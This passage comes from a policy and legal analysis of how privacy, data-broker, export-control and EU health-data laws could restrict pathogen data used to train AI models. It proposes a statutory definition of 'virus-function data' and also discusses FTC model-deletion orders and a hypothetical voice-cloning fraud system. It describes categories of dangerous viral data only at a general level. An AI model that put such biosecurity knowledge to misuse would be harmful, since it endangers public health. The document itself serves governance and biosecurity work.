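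However, the regulations present all of these as negative impacts on consumers' privacy. The final weighing is lopsided because the business counts benefits to itself, the consumer, other stakeholders and the public, but counts only the risks to consumers' privacy. A company that trained a model on identifiable patients' virus samples could count the vaccines the model might help produce, but the rules would not clearly require it to count an epidemic the model might help cause. The GDPR's legitimate interests test has a similar imbalance.

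### Whether the agency can stop risky processing

The goal of a risk assessment under the regulations is to limit or prevent any use of personal information whose privacy risks exceed its benefits. The November 2024 draft would have banned such uses directly. The final version only repeats the CCPA's statement of the goal, and the business decides for itself whether to go ahead.

A regulator would also find it hard to check that decision. CalPrivacy and the Attorney General can demand a business's risk assessment report at any time, and the business has 30 days to hand it over. The report must describe the purpose, the data, the safeguards and the decision to proceed. It does not have to list the benefits or the negative impacts, because CalPrivacy dropped the requirement to document them. A company could therefore submit a complete report that leaves out the comparison its decision was based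 on. To find out more, CalPrivacy would have to question the company or conduct an audit, which can be unannounced.

The agency can order a business to stop breaking the law and can fine it after a hearing, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1798.199.55*. Failing to carry out a required assessment and using personal information disproportionately are both violations. Even without a ban, the agency could therefore argue that processing is disproportionate when its harms to consumers clearly exceed its benefits. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a general word in the statute, and a company would certainly point out that the agency had abandoned an explicit prohibition.

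The deadlines also weaken the system. A business must assess new processing before starting it, but has until 31 December 2027 to assess processing that was already under way when the rules took effect. The first summaries are due on 1 April 2028 and mostly contain the number of assessments and the types of data involved.

### Security audits and automated decisions

The cybersecurity rules require protections that would suit dangerous pathogen data, but they apply to other data. Businesses whose processing creates a significant security risk must have an annual audit, with the first deadlines phased in up to April 2030. The auditor checks measures that a laboratory would also want for its mutation file, such as encryption, strong log-in procedures, access limited to people who need it, records of who did what, and software that detects attempts to copy data out.

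The auditor, though, assesses how well the business protects personal information, so a server that holds only viral measurements would fall outside the audit. If the server also holds patient records, the security measures that protect them would protect the measurements too. The auditor may be an employee, if sufficiently independent, and cannot rely mainly on what management says. The business sends the agency a signed certificate that it has completed the audit, but does not routinely send the audit report.

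The rules on automated decisions have even less to do with dangerous abilities. From January 2027, a business that already uses automated technology for significant decisions must tell consumers about it, explain how it works on request, and let them opt out, with some exceptions. These rights could help someone if a system wrongly refuses them a loan. But a chatbot that gives advice on growing viruses makes no such decision, and neither does a system that clones voices.

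### One deletion request to every data broker

California's Delete Act regulates data brokers, businesses that sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Before the Act, residents had to ask each broker separately to delete their records. They can now make a single request through a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Since August 2026, registered brokers have had to check DROP at least every 45 days and delete the records of people who have asked.

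This is broader than deletion under the CCPA, because it covers information that a broker obtained from anyone, not only from the consumer. The act still has exceptions, which the Vermont Legislature's *California Delete Act Exemptions* (2026) reproduces. They include some medical information, and information that the broker reasonably needs for purposes that would justify refusing an ordinary CCPA request.

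The single request does little about training that has already happened. Suppose a broker sold a million profiles to an AI developer in June, and one of the people profiled used DROP in September. The broker must delete its own copy and tell its service providers and contractors to do the same. The act does not require the broker to recall the copy it sold, and the developer can keep a model trained on it. The person could send the developer a CCPA request, but they would first have to know that the developer had their profile, and the developer could then argue that it need not delete data it did not collect from them. Senate Bill 361, passed in 2025, helps a little by requiring brokers to disclose, when they register, whether they have sold data to developers of generative AI in the past year.

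The act is more useful before training. A developer that buys data after a person's request should receive a file without that person's data, which could keep a private address or telephone number out of a later model.

### What California has enforced

California's cases have mostly concerned advertising and data sales. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) describes a decision against Hertz for ignoring browser signals refusing the sale of personal data and for making it needlessly difficult to opt out. FedEx was penalized the same month for sharing website visitors' information with advertisers, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*. Earlier, the retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million, and PlayOn Sports, which sells tickets to school sports events, paid $1.1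 million.

The agency has also brought 17 actions against data brokers. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that in September 2026 the agency announced a $36,400 fine against a Virginia company for registering late, and that the company promised to honour DROP requests. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board decisions* lists an August order against another broker, LocateSmarter, under both the CCPA and the Delete Act.

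None of the cases in the agency's November 2026 summary involved AI training or a system that threatened people's safety. The General Motors settlement came closest, because it concerned the reuse of old driving data for an unrelated product. A regulator could make the same objection to a developer that trains on old customer records. But opt-out failures are much easier to prove, because an investigator can test a website from outside, while training happens on a company's own computers.

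One order shows how firmly the California Privacy Protection Agency can act. It required Filson, a clothing retailer, to stop within 30 days selling or sharing Californians' device data with advertising technology companies, until it could certify that it had met detailed conditions, including audits and staff training. The agency reduced the fine to $217,987 because Filson could not pay a multi-million-dollar one. An order that stops processing until a company proves it can comply would suit a careless AI developer well, although Filson's processing was for ordinary advertising and the company agreed to the terms.

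### Federal orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than California and made companies destroy models built from unlawfully obtained data. Lawyers call this remedy model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC relies mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In some cases it also relies on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires parental consent before a company collects data from children under 13.

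The first well-known order came in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. It had used a personality quiz to collect data from Facebook users and their friends, after telling the users that the quiz would not collect their names or other identifying information. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms or equations derived even partly from that data. The company had already gone bankrupt and did not contest the case, so the order mattered mainly as a precedent.

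Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face templates of users who had not consented, and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures.

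| Company and year of settlement | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy, besides data |
|---|---|---|
| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Its Kurbo app collected children's data without proper parental consent | Algorithms derived from the data |
| Ring (2023) | Staff and contractors could watch customers' private videos, and the company used videos to train algorithms without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
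| Rite Aid (2023) | Its face recognition wrongly marked customers as shoplifters | Algorithms developed from the images |
| Avast (2024) | It sold browsing data after promising to protect users from tracking | Products and algorithms derived from the data |

The Rite Aid case is the most relevant to dangerous AI. The FTC objected that the system's false matches led staff to follow, search or accuse customers. It also banned the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The other three cases in the table concerned how a company had obtained, used or sold data, regardless of whether the resulting model could hurt anyone.

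The FTC finalised another order of this type in January 2025, requiring the location data broker Gravy Analytics to delete past location data and products developed from it. It is unclear how much the commission has used the remedy since then, and federal policy has moved against it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the commission cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. That order did not require the company to destroy a model, but its cancellation suggests that the commission would now hesitate to require a company to do so.

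These orders show that a company can lose its model over a data violation, but most of them were settlements, so courts have hardly tested the remedy. They were also issued under federal consumer law. The CCPA provision on the agency's orders lists stopping violations and paying fines, but not destroying models. California could still negotiate for destruction in a settlement, as it did for the deletion of General Motors' driving data. It could also argue that a company continues to break the law while it holds a model that can output unlawfully collected information.

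Section 5 has one advantage over both privacy laws, which is that its unfairness test does not require personal data. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In theory, the FTC could use this test against a company that carelessly sold the mutation file to anyone who asked, since people cannot reasonably avoid an epidemic. The orders described above do not go nearly that far, and a court might well say that Congress should decide whether to regulate pathogen data.

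### A fraud system trained on public posts

Suppose a company copies the public posts, photographs and voice clips of 500,000 Californians from social media. It trains a system to imitate these people and sells it to criminals, who use it to ask their relatives for money. The system is obviously dangerous, and the data is plainly about people.

The company must first qualify as a business under the CCPA. With only $5 million in revenue, it would fall below the revenue threshold. Copying 500,000 people's posts would not by itself meet the separate threshold of 100,000 residents, which counts only residents whose information a business buys, sells or shares. The company might be selling personal information if its system can reproduce people's details, but the state would have to prove that. This example therefore assumes that the company earns $40 million and that the law applies.

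The public-information exclusion then takes most of the posts outside the law's scope. They are not personal information if the company reasonably believes that people lawfully made them public. The exclusion depends on how the information became public, so the company's plan to commit fraud makes no difference.

Voice recordings may fall outside the exclusion if they count as biometric information, which depends on whether the company uses them, or intends to use them, to establish identity. The state would have a good argument if the system were designed to fool a bank's voice check. The company could reply that deceiving a grandmother over the phone does not establish anyone's identity. The law would also still cover posts the company took from a private group, if the people who wrote them had restricted who could see them.

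| Duty or right | Ordinary public posts | Voice recordings that count as biometric | Posts from a private group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary and proportionate use | Does not apply | Applies, and the company would fail | Applies, and the company would fail |
| Right to delete | Does not apply | Doubtful, because the company copied them from a platform | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Right to limit sensitive uses | Does not apply | Applies if the company uses them to identify people, unless an exemption covers the use | Applies only to sensitive details, with the same exemptions |
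| Risk assessment | Does not apply | Required if the company uses them to identify people | Required if they contain sensitive details or the company sells them |
| Delete Act | Does not apply | Applies if the company sells the recordings | Applies if the company sells the posts |

The deepfake language in the agency's November 2024 draft would have fit this company's system well. But even that draft would not have required an assessment for the ordinary public posts, because it too applied only to training on personal information.

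Fraud and identity theft are crimes regardless of the data a system was trained on, so prosecutors could charge the company's managers if the managers knew what their customers were doing. The CCPA would add a case about the voice recordings and the private posts. The company could weaken that case by deleting the private posts and retraining on the public ones, which might be enough to imitate how someone writes.

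## Writing a legal definition of dangerous data

A law that covered the laboratory's file of viral mutations would need a test for restricting data that doesn't depend on whether the data is about people. The people who hold the data would have to be able to apply the test themselves, because a virologist about to post a file online needs to know whether the law allows it and cannot train two large AI models to find out.

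### Four ways to draft a definition

A legislature could list the content it wants to restrict, as export control law does for biological materials. The US Commerce Control List names dozens of viruses, bacteria and toxins, and a scientist can quickly look one up. But a list of names cannot include a virus that nobody has discovered yet. A law that restricted all data about the listed viruses would also cover harmless facts, such as how to store a blood sample.

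The definition could instead depend on what the data would enable an AI model to do, as in the Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) scale that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data. This kind of definition fits the law's purpose and covers new viruses without an amendment. Its weakness is that the same data could count as dangerous or harmless depending on the model trained on it. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, for example, removing viral proteins from the training data clearly weakened only the larger models.

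Quantity is easier to check. The US Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data, for example, applies to health records only when they cover more than 10,000 people. A rule for pathogens could count the mutations that a laboratory has tested. A threshold like this would exempt small studies, and it suits training data because models usually need many examples. But it would miss short, dangerous documents that someone could give a model along with a question. In 2012 two research groups showed how bird flu could gain the ability to spread between mammals. Five mutations were enough, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast interview with Jassi Pannu, and a document listing only those five would fall below any practical threshold.

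The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 uses a test of purpose, banning biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same virus can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. A similar test for data would spare honest researchers, but it would not stop them from publishing dangerous files. A virologist who posts the mutation file to help vaccine designers has a peaceful purpose, so the law would not cover the file until someone with a hostile purpose had downloaded it.

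One law can combine these methods by having different people use different ones. The experts who decide which kinds of data to restrict should use the ability test, since they can study the evidence and revise their decisions. Scientists need a rule about content and quantity that they can apply without knowing what a future model will learn. Purpose matters most when someone asks for access to restricted data.

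### The BDL scale

Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, urged governments and research funders to restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data. They built on a statement that more than 100 researchers endorsed after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. The statement called for a system to control access to data, but its signatories did not endorse this scale.

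The longer paper by Bloomfield and colleagues describes the five levels. Their name resembles that of the biosafety levels laboratories use for physical containment, but the two systems do not correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Most biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Virus genomes and protein structures |
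| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Tests of how well a virus binds to tissue from different species |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause illness, or evade immunity and treatment | Laboratory measurements of those traits |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Sequences of variants that tests have shown to spread more easily |

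Most data stays at BDL-0 because most biology has nothing to do with how viruses cause pandemics. Pannu guesses about 99% does, but says in The Cognitive Revolution interview that nobody tracks these datasets well enough to know the real number. Pannu expects restrictions at the top levels to affect perhaps dozens of laboratories or fewer, and thinks many of those already limit access informally. Private laboratories are the main unknown, because the government knows much less about their work than about research it funds.

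However, the 99% figure is a share of the data, not of scientists, and BDL-1, read literally, is broader than that figure suggests. It includes sequences from any virus that infects an animal, plant or fungus, so it would affect people who study diseases of tomatoes or honeybees. It also includes protein structures that software predicts from a sequence, so a researcher could create new restricted data without doing an experiment, by running old public sequences through such software.

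The BDL scale covers less than its name suggests. All the restricted levels concern viruses, so data on anthrax or plague bacteria stays at BDL-0. Pannu justifies this in the interview by saying that anthrax does not spread between people and antibiotics work against it, whereas a new pandemic virus might have no treatment. This is a sensible priority for a first law, but the scale would not cover most of the weapons text that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out, or software exploits.

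### Why only new data

Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only newly created data. A legislature cannot recall a virus genome that thousands of people have already downloaded, and a ban on sharing it would burden careful researchers without removing the copies other people have. New measurements are easier to control because producing them takes a laboratory, money and expertise, and the law can apply before anyone shares them outside the laboratory.

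The law would achieve little at first, because anyone could still cheaply train a model on the viral data that is already public. The benefit would grow as laboratories produced larger and better datasets. If the existing data turned out to be good enough for a dangerous model, the benefit might never come.

A cut-off date also creates disputes about what is new. A laboratory might correct an old file, add a hundred results to it, or merge several public collections into one that is much easier to train on. The merged collection contains no new measurements, but it could save a developer months of work. The law should probably cover the added results but exempt the merged collection, since anyone could merge the same public data.

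### The scientific assumptions behind the levels

Bloomfield and colleagues present the scale as a vocabulary and a set of hypotheses for others to test. It assumes that data mostly gives a model abilities closely related to the data's content, and that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone. If models that predict viral traits from sequences alone keep improving, the gap between BDL-1 and the higher levels will no longer make sense. A law on new measurements would then come too late, because the dangerous data would be the sequences that are already public.

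The top two levels can also be hard to tell apart before an experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues want the lead scientist to classify a dataset before collecting it. But one of their examples for BDL-4 is sequence data from variants shown to be more transmissible, more virulent or better at escaping immunity, and a scientist often learns this only from the experiment. The mutation file might start at BDL-3 and move to BDL-4 when the results arrive. A workable law would therefore need a second classification after the experiment and before anyone shares the results.

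### "Reasonably anticipated"

The US government has long asked scientists to judge whether research is dangerous. Under its policies on dual-use research (research that could help or harm people), they must decide whether anyone could have "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would make a pathogen more infectious. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise this phrase because people without the right expertise have to guess. Two universities can reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment, and scientists lose time arguing about which rules apply. Ethics committees have a similar problem when they must weigh the harms and benefits of studies far outside their members' fields.

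The BDL scale has the same fault. The definition of every level from 1 to 4 begins with data "reasonably anticipated to enable an AI system to learn" something. This is a harder judgment than the one in the older policies, because the scientist must predict both what the experiment will show and what an AI model will learn from it. A virologist who can predict the results may have no idea what a model will learn from them.

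Bloomfield and colleagues know that the levels are not ready to become law. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to turn them into objective rules. The rules would specify the virus families, the traits measured and the amount of data. Like a speed limit, they would sometimes fit a case badly, but they would be clearer than an instruction to be careful.

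Precise rules also go out of date, and laboratories can evade them. If the Board restricts datasets with 500 or more mutations, some laboratories will stop at 499. The Board would have to revise its rules regularly, as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend, and a legislature would have to let it do so without a new law each time. Precise rules are still better than a vague standard here, because a mistaken publication is permanent.

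### The exception for outbreaks

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because doctors and vaccine designers need that data quickly. The article in *Science* suggests that panels of experts could make such exceptions.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post that otherwise supports the proposal, considers how this exception would have worked in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how it attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this research might have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4. A panel would have had to lift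 the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and perhaps before the panel had ever met.

The criticism is strong, and Pannu's own account of the pandemic adds to it. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Pannu explains that vaccine designers knew which protein to target because others had studied the original SARS virus years earlier. The SARS outbreak was long over by 2020, so an exception for the pathogen causing the current outbreak would not have released restricted data on the original virus, although approved researchers could already have had access to that data.

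The exception could also be too wide. HIV and seasonal influenza cause significant disease every year, so a broad reading would exempt both permanently. Because HIV is a retrovirus, exempting it would remove the restriction where the evidence for restriction is strongest.

A better exception would start automatically and end on a set date. For instance, if a national health agency reported that people had caught a new virus, restrictions on data about its whole family could lift for 90 days, and the panel would then decide whether to extend the period. Laboratories might publish dangerous results during a false alarm, and nobody could withdraw them afterwards. That risk seems worth taking for most data on a new virus, given how much sharing data early helped in 2020, but perhaps not for results on variants that scientists have deliberately made more dangerous.

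### "Highly sensitive" data in the EU

European Union law already has a category for data that could endanger the public without identifying anyone. The *Data Governance Act* (2022) sets conditions for reusing certain protected data held by public bodies. Article 5(13) allows other EU laws to classify some of these bodies' non-personal data as "highly sensitive" if sending it outside the EU could put at risk objectives "such as safety and public health". The European Commission must then set special conditions for transfers. These can limit who receives the data or how they use it, and in exceptional cases can restrict the transfer itself.

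The category covers only the data that another law assigns to it. The European Health Data Space, the EU's 2025 law on sharing health records, uses it for some data derived from patients' records, but the concern there is still privacy. Inside Privacy's *EU rules restricting the international transfers of non personal data* explains that the restrictions serve partly to stop anonymous data from becoming personal again. No one has yet used the category for data that is dangerous because of what it reveals about a virus.

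Even if the EU did so, most copies of the mutation file would not be covered. The relevant chapter of the act excludes data held by educational establishments and private companies. A government institute's file would qualify only if the law already protected it on one of four grounds, which include commercial confidentiality and intellectual property but not danger. If a government protected the file for reasons of public security instead, the chapter would not apply. The special conditions also concern only transfers abroad, so they would not stop a developer in the EU from training a model on the file.

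The Digital Omnibus would repeal the Data Governance Act but keep the category. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) shows the clause almost unchanged in a new Article 32x(7) of the EU's Data Act. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would also move the rules on reuse into the Data Act.

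The Commission's proposal appears to contain a mistake. Under the current act, a company permitted to reuse non-personal data may send it only to countries for which the special conditions are met. The corresponding sentence in the proposal refers to the paragraphs on contracts, guidance and approved countries, but omits the one on highly sensitive data. If nobody corrects this, the Commission could still set special conditions, but a company could argue that it need not follow them.

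The European category is useful mainly as a precedent. It shows that EU legislators have accepted public safety as a reason to restrict non-personal data, and are willing to name the general category in one law and leave the details to other laws. A statute on dangerous data could use the same structure, but it would have to cover universities and companies, and publication as well as transfer.

### The US rule on bulk data

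The Justice Department's rule (28 CFR Part 202) took effect in April 2025. It is meant to keep large collections of Americans' sensitive data from six "countries of concern", including China and Russia, and from people and companies connected to them. According to the 2024 executive order behind it, these countries could use such data for espionage and blackmail, and to improve their AI systems. The rule bans some transactions, such as selling the data, and allows others only with security measures.

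It applies when the data covers more than a set number of Americans or their devices:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale molecular data, such as a person's proteins or gene activity | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face images and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
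| Certain combinations of identifiers, such as a name linked to a device number | 100,000 people |

The rule adds up all transactions between the same two parties over twelve months, so a broker cannot avoid it by selling 9,000 health records to a buyer in May and 9,000 more to the same buyer in June. It does not combine sales to unconnected buyers. There is no minimum for data about government employees and sensitive government locations, because even one record could be harmful.

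The rule applies even if the seller has anonymised or encrypted the data, which is its most important difference from the GDPR. A hostile government may be able to re-identify people, and it can learn about a population from genomes without knowing whose they are. Pathogen data is also still dangerous with names removed.

However, the rule is still about people. Its definition of human molecular data expressly excludes pathogen data contained in the same files. Suppose an American hospital company wanted to sell a Chinese developer 50,000 virus sequences linked to patients' medical records. The rule would ban the sale because of the health records, even if the patients' names were removed. If the company sold only the virus sequences, the rule would not apply. A legislature could copy the thresholds and the treatment of anonymised data, but the thresholds would need to count something other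 than people.

### Export controls and published information

Export controls come closer to covering the mutation file because they apply to technical information about dangerous things. The US Export Administration Regulations may require a company to get a licence before sending another country the technology for developing or producing a listed virus. Showing the technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export too. The mutation file might qualify as controlled technology if its virus is on the list and the measurements would help someone develop a modified version.

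But the regulations exclude published information, which means information that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. They also exclude most fundamental research whose results the researchers intend to publish. EU export law has similar exemptions for information in the public domain and for basic scientific research. A company that keeps the mutation file secret may therefore need a licence to email it to one customer abroad, while a university can usually post it publicly without one.

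The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep an advantage over foreign governments, since a licence cannot protect what they can already read. It is much harder to justify for data that could help anyone train a dangerous model, because open publication is then the worst outcome and the exemption gives people a reason to publish.

The Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, whose Rotterdam laboratory had carried out one of the 2012 bird flu studies, to get an export licence before publishing the results in *Science*. He applied under protest and received one. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether publishing such research requires a licence.

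A statute on dangerous data should therefore regulate first publication explicitly and exempt only data that was already public when the law took effect. Export controls would then probably apply as well. Researchers barred from publishing a dataset could no longer say they intend to publish it, so they would lose the exemption for fundamental research and might need a licence to share the data with a colleague abroad. The drafters would have to decide whether both sets of rules should apply.

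### A definition for virus-function data

The following draft defines dangerous data by listed content and a quantity. It leaves the question of ability to the Pathogen Data Board, which would choose the virus families.

> "Virus-function data" means a dataset that links at least 500 variants of a virus to laboratory measurements of how well each variant infects human cells, spreads, causes illness, escapes immunity or resists treatment. The virus must belong to a family on the Board's published list, and the dataset must have been created after this law takes effect. Datasets on the same virus that one organisation creates within two years count as one dataset. The definition applies whether or not the data relates to an identifiable person. It excludes genetic sequences without such measurements, and data on any virus family for which an outbreak notice is in force.

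The number 500 is only an illustration. No published experiment shows how many measurements a model needs before it becomes dangerous, and the number will differ between viruses. The Board would need to set the figure and lower it if newer models became dangerous with fewer measurements.

**A dataset it should catch.** The laboratory's file covers several thousand mutations, well over the threshold, so the definition applies if the laboratory creates the file after the law takes effect and the virus family is on the list. Deleting patients' details would not exempt the file, and neither would releasing it in ten parts, because the parts count together. If two laboratories each tested 400 mutations, however, the definition would cover neither dataset, and a developer could combine their results. The drafters could close this gap by counting all published results on a virus, but then a scientist's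 duties would depend on what other people had published.

A public health agency collects 20,000 influenza sequences, with the date and place of each sample, to help choose the next vaccine. The definition excludes this dataset because it contains no measurements of what the variants do, although BDL-1 would include it. The law should exclude it because the evidence for restricting influenza sequences is weak, and delays in sharing them could leave people with a worse vaccine.

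The hospital company from the earlier example would present a borderline case if it kept its 50,000 virus sequences but removed everything about the patients except a score from 1 to 5 for how ill each one became. If nobody could identify the patients, the GDPR would no longer apply. The draft would not clearly apply either, because a doctor's score is not a laboratory measurement of the virus and also reflects the patient's age, general health and treatment. But a model might still learn from the 50,000 examples which mutations make the illness worse.

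The drafters could replace "laboratory measurements" with "information". That would cover the hospital's file and many ordinary clinical studies, though no experiment has shown that scores like these give a model a dangerous ability. However, if the definition leaves the file out, the company could publish it the next day, and no later amendment could undo that. A reasonable compromise is to keep the narrow wording but require anyone with a large dataset that links virus variants to illness to notify the Board before publishing it. The Board would have 30 days to add the dataset to the restricted category, and if it did not answer in time, the holder could publish.

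## Choosing the duties and the law to put them in

A definition of virus-function data restricts nothing until a law attaches duties to that data. Drafters can start with the duties in the GDPR, but they have to check which ones work for the laboratory's file of viral mutations, since it has no data subject.

### Which duties work without a data subject

| Duty or right in the GDPR | Works without a data subject? | Reason, and who could stand in |
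|---|---|---|
| Consent | No | Nobody can consent for everyone an epidemic might infect. A regulator's permit would have to replace it. |
| Access | No | People use this right to check what a controller knows about them, and the file contains nothing about anyone. |
| Portability | No | People use it to take their own data to another service. Here the aim is to limit copying. |
| Objection | No | It depends on the objector's own situation. A public health agency could object to a risky project instead. |
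| Purpose limitation | Yes, with changes | No data subject has expectations against which to judge a new use, so a regulator would have to judge it. |
| Security | Yes | Encryption and access logs protect any data. The level of protection would depend on the danger to the public. |
| Impact assessment | Yes, with changes | The holder would assess misuse by strangers, and consult biosecurity experts in place of data subjects. |
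| Record-keeping | Yes | The holder would record who has received a copy. |
| Breach notice | Partly | The regulator and health agencies need to know quickly, but a public warning could advertise a stolen file. |
| Transfer limits | Yes, with changes | The test would be whether the other country restricts access to such data, not whether it protects privacy. |

Without data subjects, the regulator would also lose many of the people who report violations, since nobody could complain about finding their own data in the mutation file as they can about finding their photograph in a face-search service. The people most likely to notice misuse of the file are those who work with it, so the law would need to protect laboratory staff who report problems and let the regulator inspect without waiting for a complaint. It should also drop the GDPR's lighter record-keeping rules for small organisations,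 because a company with ten employees can hold as dangerous a file as a large one.

Researchers would need rights that the GDPR does not give them. Under a permit system, a virologist has to justify a project to the state, and the state may be slow, mistaken or unfair. The virologist therefore needs a deadline for the decision, written reasons for it and a right to appeal.

### Purpose limitation in AI systems

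Purpose limitation can restrain even a developer that obtained a dataset lawfully, but critics think it no longer suits modern computing. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) collects their objections. Some argue that large datasets become valuable only when companies can reuse them repeatedly for unplanned purposes, and two legal scholars concluded in 2016 that the principle would have to be abandoned. Some reuse is plainly useful, such as using recordings from voice-operated devices to train a system that predicts health problems from speech.

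Biega and Finck defend the principle. They studied systems that profile people, personalise services or make decisions, and concluded that these systems could use much less data. In a 2008 study of personalised search, each additional piece of information about users improved the results less than the one before. In later simulations, researchers randomly shuffled search queries and product ratings in users' profiles and still got good recommendations.

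This evidence supports data minimisation more directly than purpose limitation, and it may not hold for viruses. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, viral data made more difference to larger models, so the developer of a virus model could truthfully argue that it needs all the data it can get. A rule for the mutation file would have to depend on what the developer plans to do, because it will often be impossible to show that the developer could manage with less data.

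Biega and Finck also identify four practical obstacles. The principles are hard to turn into something engineers can measure, and regulators have given engineers little concrete guidance. Using less data can make a system less fair to some groups. Removing personal data from a trained model is expensive. Regulators also do not enforce the law enough. The fairness problem largely disappears when the data are measurements of viruses, but the other three remain.

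A stated purpose can also be too vague. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning Under the GDPR*, doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a purpose, because it does not help people foresee what will happen to their data. They treat training, validating and applying a model as separate stages, each of which may involve a change of purpose. Their examples come from sales, but the point applies equally to pathogen data. A regulator would learn almost nothing about a project from the purpose "training an AI model", but would learn from "choosing antibodies to test against this virus" who needs the results and when the work is finished.

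### Binding a model to the purpose of its data

Under the GDPR, purpose limitation stops applying once a controller has made the data truly anonymous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, argue that it should still apply. Their example is a university hospital that trains a model to detect depression and anxiety from recordings of its patients' voices. If the dataset and the model are both anonymous, the hospital can give either to an insurance company, which could use it to screen people who phone for a quote.

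*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* proposes two rules. The first would let a developer train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The second would require anyone training a model on an existing dataset to prove what those purposes were, even if the data is now anonymous. In a 2025 talk with the same title, the same researchers still described the reuse of anonymised data and trained models as outside the GDPR and the AI Act.

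The insurer in this example could use the model on anyone whose voice it can record, so most of the people at risk were never patients at the hospital. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want the rules to protect third parties and society as well as data subjects. They write about discrimination and the power of large companies rather than weapons, but a model of dangerous mutations also threatens people who have no connection to its training data.

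Under their procedure, a developer planning to train a model would first assess how others might use it, including in ways the developer does not intend. If any of those uses was high-risk, the developer would have to register the model with a central authority and could not publish it openly until the authority had decided whether to allow it. The authority could instead require hosted access, which lets people send questions to the model without downloading it. An authority could then control who used the hospital company's virus model, which it cannot do under the GDPR if the model is anonymous.

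One weakness of the proposal is that a stated purpose does not stop a determined attacker. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would allow free downloads of many models and bind whoever downloads them to the original purpose. Someone building a weapon would ignore that condition, so most of the protection against dangerous abilities would come from hosted access. The purpose rule would mainly restrain companies and universities, which have money and reputations to lose.

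A permitted purpose can also be too broad to separate use from misuse. Vaccine designers want to know which mutations help a virus escape immunity, but an attacker would too, so the purpose has to specify what the user will do with that knowledge.

Read literally, the first rule is also too strict, because it allows no new purposes. It could have kept designers of COVID-19 vaccines from using a model trained on earlier research into the original SARS virus. Elsewhere in the paper, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier refer to "compatible" purposes, as the GDPR does, and that version is better.

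The rule fits general-purpose models worst. Their developers train them on billions of pages that people wrote for many different reasons. A regulator would have to either forbid this training or accept "general use" as a purpose, which would restrict nothing.

Most of these problems shrink if the rule covers only a short list of dangerous datasets. When the laboratory created the mutation file, it would choose the file's permitted purposes from a list in the law. Any model trained on the file would be limited to the same purposes. The regulator could approve new purposes, and do so quickly during an outbreak.

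### The European Health Data Space

The closest working model for such permits is the European Health Data Space. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which created it, requires hospitals, companies and research institutions to make health data available for "secondary use", meaning uses other than the patient's care, such as research and policymaking. Each member state must designate at least one health data access body to decide who may use the data.

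An applicant must name everyone who would have access, explain the intended use and its benefits, and describe safeguards against misuse. The access body grants a permit only if the purpose is listed in Article 53, the data is necessary for it, and the applicant has suitable expertise. Training AI systems can qualify as scientific research in health or care. The body must also consider risks to national defence and public security, and can issue the permit only if the applicant has sufficiently reduced them. The GDPR has no duty this clear to consider danger to strangers.

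Approved users then work in a secure research environment. Under Article 73, only people named in the permit can enter it, each has a separate user identity, and the access body must keep logs of access for at least a year. Outside auditors check the system. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once, by up to ten more. The body must delete the data from the environment within six months after the permit expires.

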